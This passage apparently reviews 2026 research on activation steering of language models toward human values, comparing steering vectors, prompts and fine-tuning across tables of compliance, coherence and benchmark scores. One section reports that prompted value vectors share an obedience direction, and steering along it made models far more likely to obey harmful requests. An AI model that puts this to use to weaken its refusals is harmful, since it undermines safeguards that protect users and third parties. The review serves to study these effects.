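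Value-Isolating Activation Steering (VIAS) changes the contrast pairs instead. The model answers each scenario twice, once with a prompt listing all the relevant values and once with a prompt that omits one. Mittal and colleagues kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first response complied with the omitted value, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. This filter cut about 2,965 candidate pairs per model to 384 for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral.

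The new vectors overlapped much less, with average absolute cosines of 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Noise could explain some of the drop, because Qwen had only 384 pairs, about 18 per value, and random errors in long vectors tend to be at right angles. Noise can't explain all of it, since Phi had nearly as many pairs as Mistral but far more overlap.

Lower overlap did not let the researchers control each value independently. They steered towards each value and divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio well above 1 would indicate selective steering. The ratios were −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, the target value became slightly worse on average while the others changed more.

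VIAS could still help a model comply with several values at once. The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which the judge found the response complied with every relevant value. In the fine-tuning row, the researchers trained small add-on weights on each model's own compliant responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
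| Ordinary vector | 60.4 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| VIAS vector | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Prompt and ordinary vector | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Prompt and VIAS vector | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

In Qwen and Mistral, VIAS alone did worse than a prompt listing the values. Combining the two gave the best result in every model, but the gain over the prompt alone was statistically significant only in Phi, where the prompt alone had slightly lowered compliance. A second judge model gave much lower scores, with compliance at 44 to 47 per cent without any intervention, but the same gains were significant under its scores.

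The VIAS results above use a single vector for all scenarios, averaged over every retained pair. Building a separate vector for each scenario from only the relevant values gave no higher compliance without a prompt, so the combined gain doesn't come from fine control over individual values either. Integrity had little room to improve, since the unsteered models already complied with it more than 92 per cent of the time. Innovation had the most room, with unsteered compliance of 33 to 39 per cent.

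### Values a model has and values it is told to have

A value vector can also encode obedience to instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values, using replies to 26,334 real user queries. The intrinsic vector came from replies the model gave without special instructions, and the prompted vector from replies it gave with a system prompt to prioritise the value. For each vector, a judge model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers took the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

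The two vectors for each value overlapped, and the overlap seems to contain much of the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared parts for all ten values, the arrangement resembled Schwartz's circle, especially at the level of the four groups, but the parts that differed did not form a circle.

They then steered with each vector before and after removing its component along the other. The table shows the average increase in the target value across five languages in Qwen2.5-7B.

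| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Open answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Prompted vectors had a clear advantage on the questionnaire but almost none in open answers, so an engineer who tested only with rating scales would overestimate their advantage.

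Prompting added a similar component to the vector for every value. Subtracting each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector gave ten differences with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, even though the values themselves conflict. Steering along the average difference made models better at following unrelated instructions, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender, but also much more likely to obey harmful requests. Steering a model toward benevolence with a vector built from prompted replies could therefore weaken its safeguards.

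This may be due to how the researchers sorted the replies. Every prompted reply came with an instruction to express the value, so the replies that expressed it were also the ones that followed the instruction. The ordinary vectors of Mittal and colleagues probably share a different signal, because their study instructed the model to uphold the values in one set of replies and to violate them in the other. In that study, "comply" means behaving well rather than following instructions.

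Intrinsic vectors avoided some of the obedience problem and produced slightly more varied text, but they can still reduce general ability. For the results above, the researchers set each kind of vector to the highest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 points.

### Integrity in dilemmas

Dilemmas leave more room to measure integrity than the workplace scenarios did. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards 12 Chinese social values, including integrity, justice, freedom and the rule of law. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds the value and another that sacrifices it, often for personal or short-term gain. They built difference-of-means vectors from these choices and added them only at the layers where the two kinds of choice differed most.

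Before steering, Qwen3-8B chose the action with integrity with a probability of about 61 to 63 per cent, depending on the language. Steering raised this by 8.8 percentage points in Chinese, 13.6 in English, 13.7 in Russian and 17.9 in Japanese. Steering for the rule of law raised the probability of choosing the matching action by 29.2 points in Japanese, while steering for freedom, which is also abstract, lowered it by 0.2 points in Chinese.

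The measured side effects were small. Scores on three groups of MMLU questions changed by between −0.49 and +0.04 points, whereas a method using sparse-autoencoder features lowered them by 5.0 to 6.8 points with the same examples. The choice of layers mattered in a separate test, where steering every layer made the model's responses less consistent with the intended values and far more repetitive.

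Xu and colleagues describe the action that upholds the value as option A. If that was always its label, some of the gain could come from a bias towards the letter A, which Gao and colleagues check for by reassigning letters. Steering also improved safety scores on open questions from another Chinese benchmark, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The main results don't show how steering towards integrity affected the other 11 values, so a vector that raised all 12 equally would look just as good.

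### Steering over a whole conversation

Users can argue against the value a model is steered towards. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) steered three models during ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. Each conversation set self-direction against security or universalism against power, and the simulated user favoured either the steered value or the opposing one. After every turn, a linear probe on the assistant's activations estimated which of the two values was dominant.

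Without steering, the models generally leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user and the steering favoured opposing values, the value that matched the model's own leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether it was the user or the steering that favoured it. Steering a model towards security is therefore harder than steering it towards self-direction, and the difference is not due to how abstract the two values are.

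The effect of steering by prompt often faded. When the system prompt for Qwen3-14B favoured self-direction and the user favoured security, the probe score fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt favouring power worked for the first few turns, but by the seventh the model had returned to universalism, even though the user also favoured power. An average over all ten turns, or a test of the first reply alone, would not have shown either failure.

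Activation steering reverted less, but in some directions it made the text incoherent. The table shows a judge's coherence scores, from 0 to 100, when the user and a difference-of-means vector both steered the model in the same direction. Without steering, Qwen scored about 84 and both Llama models about 93.

| Steered towards | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 87.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
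| Security | 25.0 | 28.5 | 79.3 |
| Universalism | 86.0 | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Power | 61.1 | 84.8 | 91.7 |

The low scores came from replies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The Llama models broke down even when steered towards universalism, which they already favoured, so steering against a model's leaning can't be the only cause. A gentler version of the steering, which pushed less when the activations already pointed in the intended direction, delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it.

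The two results may also be connected, because some of the apparent persistence of activation steering could be repetition. Liscio and colleagues measured values with a probe they had not checked against human judgements, and text that repeats the same phrases about safety might keep scoring high on security. They also used only one steering strength per model, so a more careful search might find settings whose effects last without degrading the text.

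### Matching a user's own values

Training a model is the main alternative to steering or prompting it. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared all three on advice for people with different priorities. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. For each question, their system chose the two values that were both relevant to the question and important to the user.

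The researchers then prompted Llama-3.1-8B with those two values, added their steering vectors, or used a small set of trained weights for each value. Both the vectors and the weights came from the same kind of contrast pairs. They measured agreement as the rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values a judge model found in the reply. A second judge rated the reply's logic from 1 to 5.

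| Method | Agreement with the user | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with the full profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with two values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Training | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and two-value prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Training and two-value prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Used alone with the two chosen values, steering came last among the three methods and lowered logic the most. Combining methods improved agreement but lowered logic further. Choosing the relevant values mattered nearly as much as the method, since a prompt with two values did better than one that described all 19.

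The fall in logic scores may partly reflect the judge's bias against certain values, rather than harm to reasoning from steering. The judge also gave lower marks to prompted advice that favoured personal goals than to prompted advice that favoured other people. Human raters gave the combination of training and prompting 3.88, compared with the judge's 3.41, but they did not rate any steered replies. Self-enhancement values such as power were the hardest to match with every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these values conflict with the model's helpful and cautious defaults.

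In the workplace study by Mittal and colleagues, fine-tuning did worse than a prompt in two of three models. They trained each model only on its own good responses, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on pairs that showed what to prefer and what to avoid. This may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

### Before relying on a value vector

An engineer who has built a vector for integrity should start by comparing it with a prompt that asks for integrity. If the prompt does as well, it is easier to inspect and change. If the vector seems to add something, these measurements would catch most of the failures described above:

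- **Open replies to hard cases.** Rating scales favour some vectors, and a model that already shows integrity 92 per cent of the time can't improve much.
- **The actual change in every other value.** If all of them rise together, the vector probably stands for good behaviour in general. Changes in opposite values are acceptable only where the situation forces a choice.
- **Obedience to requests the model should refuse,** especially if the contrast pairs came from prompted replies.
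- **At least ten turns with a user who disagrees,** steering in both directions and checking the text for repetition.
- **Tasks unrelated to values,** including problems with written solutions, with a random vector of the same length for comparison.

Prompting is better when the values depend on the user or the situation. But its effect fades, and automatic reminders did not reliably fix this in the experiments by Liscio and colleagues. Training makes more sense when the values should stay the same in every conversation and the developer has good examples of both sides. A steering vector seems most useful to supplement a prompt that the model follows poorly, as with Phi.

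Prompts also have an advantage when two values conflict. A company might want its assistant to admit its own mistakes but never to reveal one customer's data to another. It can write that rule into a prompt, including which value comes first. Adding an integrity vector to a confidentiality vector pushes the model towards both values at every token, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.
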